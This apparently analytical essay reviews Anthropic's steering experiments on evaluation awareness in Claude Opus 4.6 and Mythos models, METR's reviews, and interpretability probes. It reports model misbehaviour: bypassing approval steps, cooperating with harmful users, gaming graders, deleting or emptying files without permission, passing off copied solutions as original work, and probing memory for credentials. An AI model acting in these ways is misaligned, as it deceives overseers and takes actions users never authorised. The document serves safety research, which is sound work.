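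Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports one of these experiments, and the two later system cards report others. The table shows how suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness affected misbehaviour in the automated audits.

| Model | Evaluation-awareness directions | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | One of four moderately increased misbehaviour | Much smaller effects |
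| Mythos Preview (early version) | All three moderately increased misbehaviour | More modest or nonsignificant effects |
| Mythos 5 | One of three clearly increased misbehaviour; another had a less consistent effect | Effects comparable to or smaller than the clearest direction's |

In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the largest increases were in cooperation with users who wanted to do harm. In Mythos 5, they were in accepting claims of authority that it couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps. The model often still identified the problem in its chain of thought before going ahead. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them.

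The Mythos 5 result is the least convincing, because some control directions raised misbehaviour by a comparable amount. With only five controls, there would also be a 3/8 chance that one of the three evaluation-awareness directions had the largest effect, even if all eight directions were interchangeable. With 97 controls, that chance would fall to 3%. There is better evidence that the same direction affects how often Mythos 5 mentions tests, because it reduced those mentions while the controls had no consistent effect on them.

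Anthropic also suppressed directions for grader awareness, with one control direction for comparison. Mythos 5 became less likely to praise its own conduct, flag minor decisions as judgment calls or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most when Anthropic suppressed the direction most specific to exploiting an AI judge. This supports the claim that the model had learned these habits partly to get higher scores from graders. Anthropic calls the effects mainly superficial and did not see a large increase in misaligned behaviour.

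A separate experiment on destructive actions is more persuasive because it compares the effects of steering with the model's activations when it isn't steered. Anthropic cut off Mythos Preview's transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive-emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless deliberation in otherwise similar transcripts. These directions therefore both influence the behaviour and help predict it, but they seem to affect how carefully the model thinks and to reveal little about its goals.

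### Limits of suppressing a direction

A direction may represent more than its name suggests. In Opus 4.6, the only direction with a clear effect contrasted a description of a test with a description of a conversation. In its later report on Mythos 5, Anthropic cites outside research suggesting that suppressing this direction may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and says that some of its experiments support this. A friendlier model might cooperate more with harmful users whether or not it suspected a test. In Mythos 5, the same direction's effects were no larger than the noise among the controls.

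A feature's label can also be misleading about whether the feature encourages or prevents bad behaviour. One Mythos Preview feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means instead. Strengthening it also stopped the search, because the model refused it as dangerous. A high reading on such a feature can therefore accompany either misbehaviour or restraint.

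Another problem is that subtracting a fixed amount changes the activation even when the model doesn't suspect a test. If the activation along the test direction is 3 when the model suspects a test and 0 when it doesn't, subtracting 2 changes these values to 1 and −2. In the second case, there was no suspicion to remove, so any change in behaviour must come from pushing the activation to an unusual value. Anthropic partly avoids this with Mythos 5 by choosing scenarios in which the model often mentioned tests, but the results may not hold for other scenarios.

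If suppressing a direction has no effect, the model may still be using the same information from elsewhere in its activations. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) for a test and (−1, −1) for real use, and a probe reads only the first entry. Setting that entry to zero reduces the probe to guessing. But a new probe can still separate (0, 1) from (0, −1), and so can the model's later layers. Researchers should therefore train a new probe after suppressing a direction to check whether the information is gone.

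In tests that tempted Opus 4.6 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the model almost never misbehaved, with or without steering. After steering, it almost stopped mentioning tests, but Anthropic applied a verbalizer to the blackmail transcripts and found that signs of unspoken awareness of being tested remained fairly common. The experiment therefore can't show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

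Even a clear effect from suppressing the direction could have more than one explanation. Opus 4.6 may behave well because it classifies the situation as a test, in which case it could behave worse in real use. Or, as Anthropic suggests, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, so suppressing the direction would impair a safeguard that also works outside tests. Researchers could compare the two explanations by steering the model on genuine misuse attempts. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, it should already comply with these attempts more often before steering.

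### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about a supporting claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

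METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness. It expected models to recognise that many of the tests were artificial, and criticised Anthropic for relying on these tests without analysing this awareness and its effects on behaviour in depth. It recommended further investigation.

METR did not discuss the steering experiments or any other specific internal reading, although the Opus 4.6 system card was among its sources. It mentioned interpretability (the study of models' internals) only when quoting a claim by Anthropic. The steering experiments were an attempt at the kind of analysis METR wanted, so the omission leaves their value unclear. METR may have thought them too limited, or it may have focused on the arguments in the risk report.

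METR also criticised Anthropic for not specifying how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. The same criticism applies to internal readings. Anthropic doesn't specify in its system cards what rate of unspoken awareness, or how large a steering effect, would change its conclusion, so readers can't tell whether 7.6% of turns is reassuring or alarming.

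METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August risk report. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They were judging the whole argument, so their conclusion does not show how much weight internal readings deserve. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both reviews.

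### The case for imperfect readings

Anthropic bases its case on behavioural tests, reviews of training data, outside testing and reports from staff, as well as internal readings. It acknowledges many of the weaknesses of its internal methods. The August risk report lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

Internal readings can also help investigators find problems even when their labels are wrong. A probe for boredom flagged a Mythos 5 transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution from a project's history and presented the result as its own engineering. A "guilt and shame" feature led Anthropic to a training task that should have provided a tool for deleting files but didn't, so Mythos Preview had emptied the files instead. Staff could confirm both problems by reading the transcripts, whatever the probe or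 feature had detected. The later stages of Mythos 5's training produced far more text than people could read, and Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of those stages.

Some readings suggest testable explanations for a model's behavior. A user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but the model stopped after one search. The verbalizer's output mentioned an exhausted token budget, although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens left. This output may reflect a mistaken belief in the model, or it may just be a common reason for stopping early. Anthropic could repeat the task without the counter, or suppress an activation direction that represents running out of tokens and see whether the model searches for longer.

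Claims about what a model knew or intended are harder to check. In the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic writes that its analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Anthropic is more cautious in the methods section, where it writes that a verbalizer's descriptions show only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. The evidence supports the more cautious wording, which people who read only the summary could easily miss.

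The readings may also become less informative as developers use them to find problems. Anthropic never used the readings as a direct training signal, but it sometimes corrected training problems they revealed. If developers keep fixing what their probes detect, the remaining problems will increasingly be those the probes miss, and a low score will become less reassuring. METR recommended reserving some alignment tests that developers never use to guide training. Anthropic could likewise reserve some probes for the final assessment.
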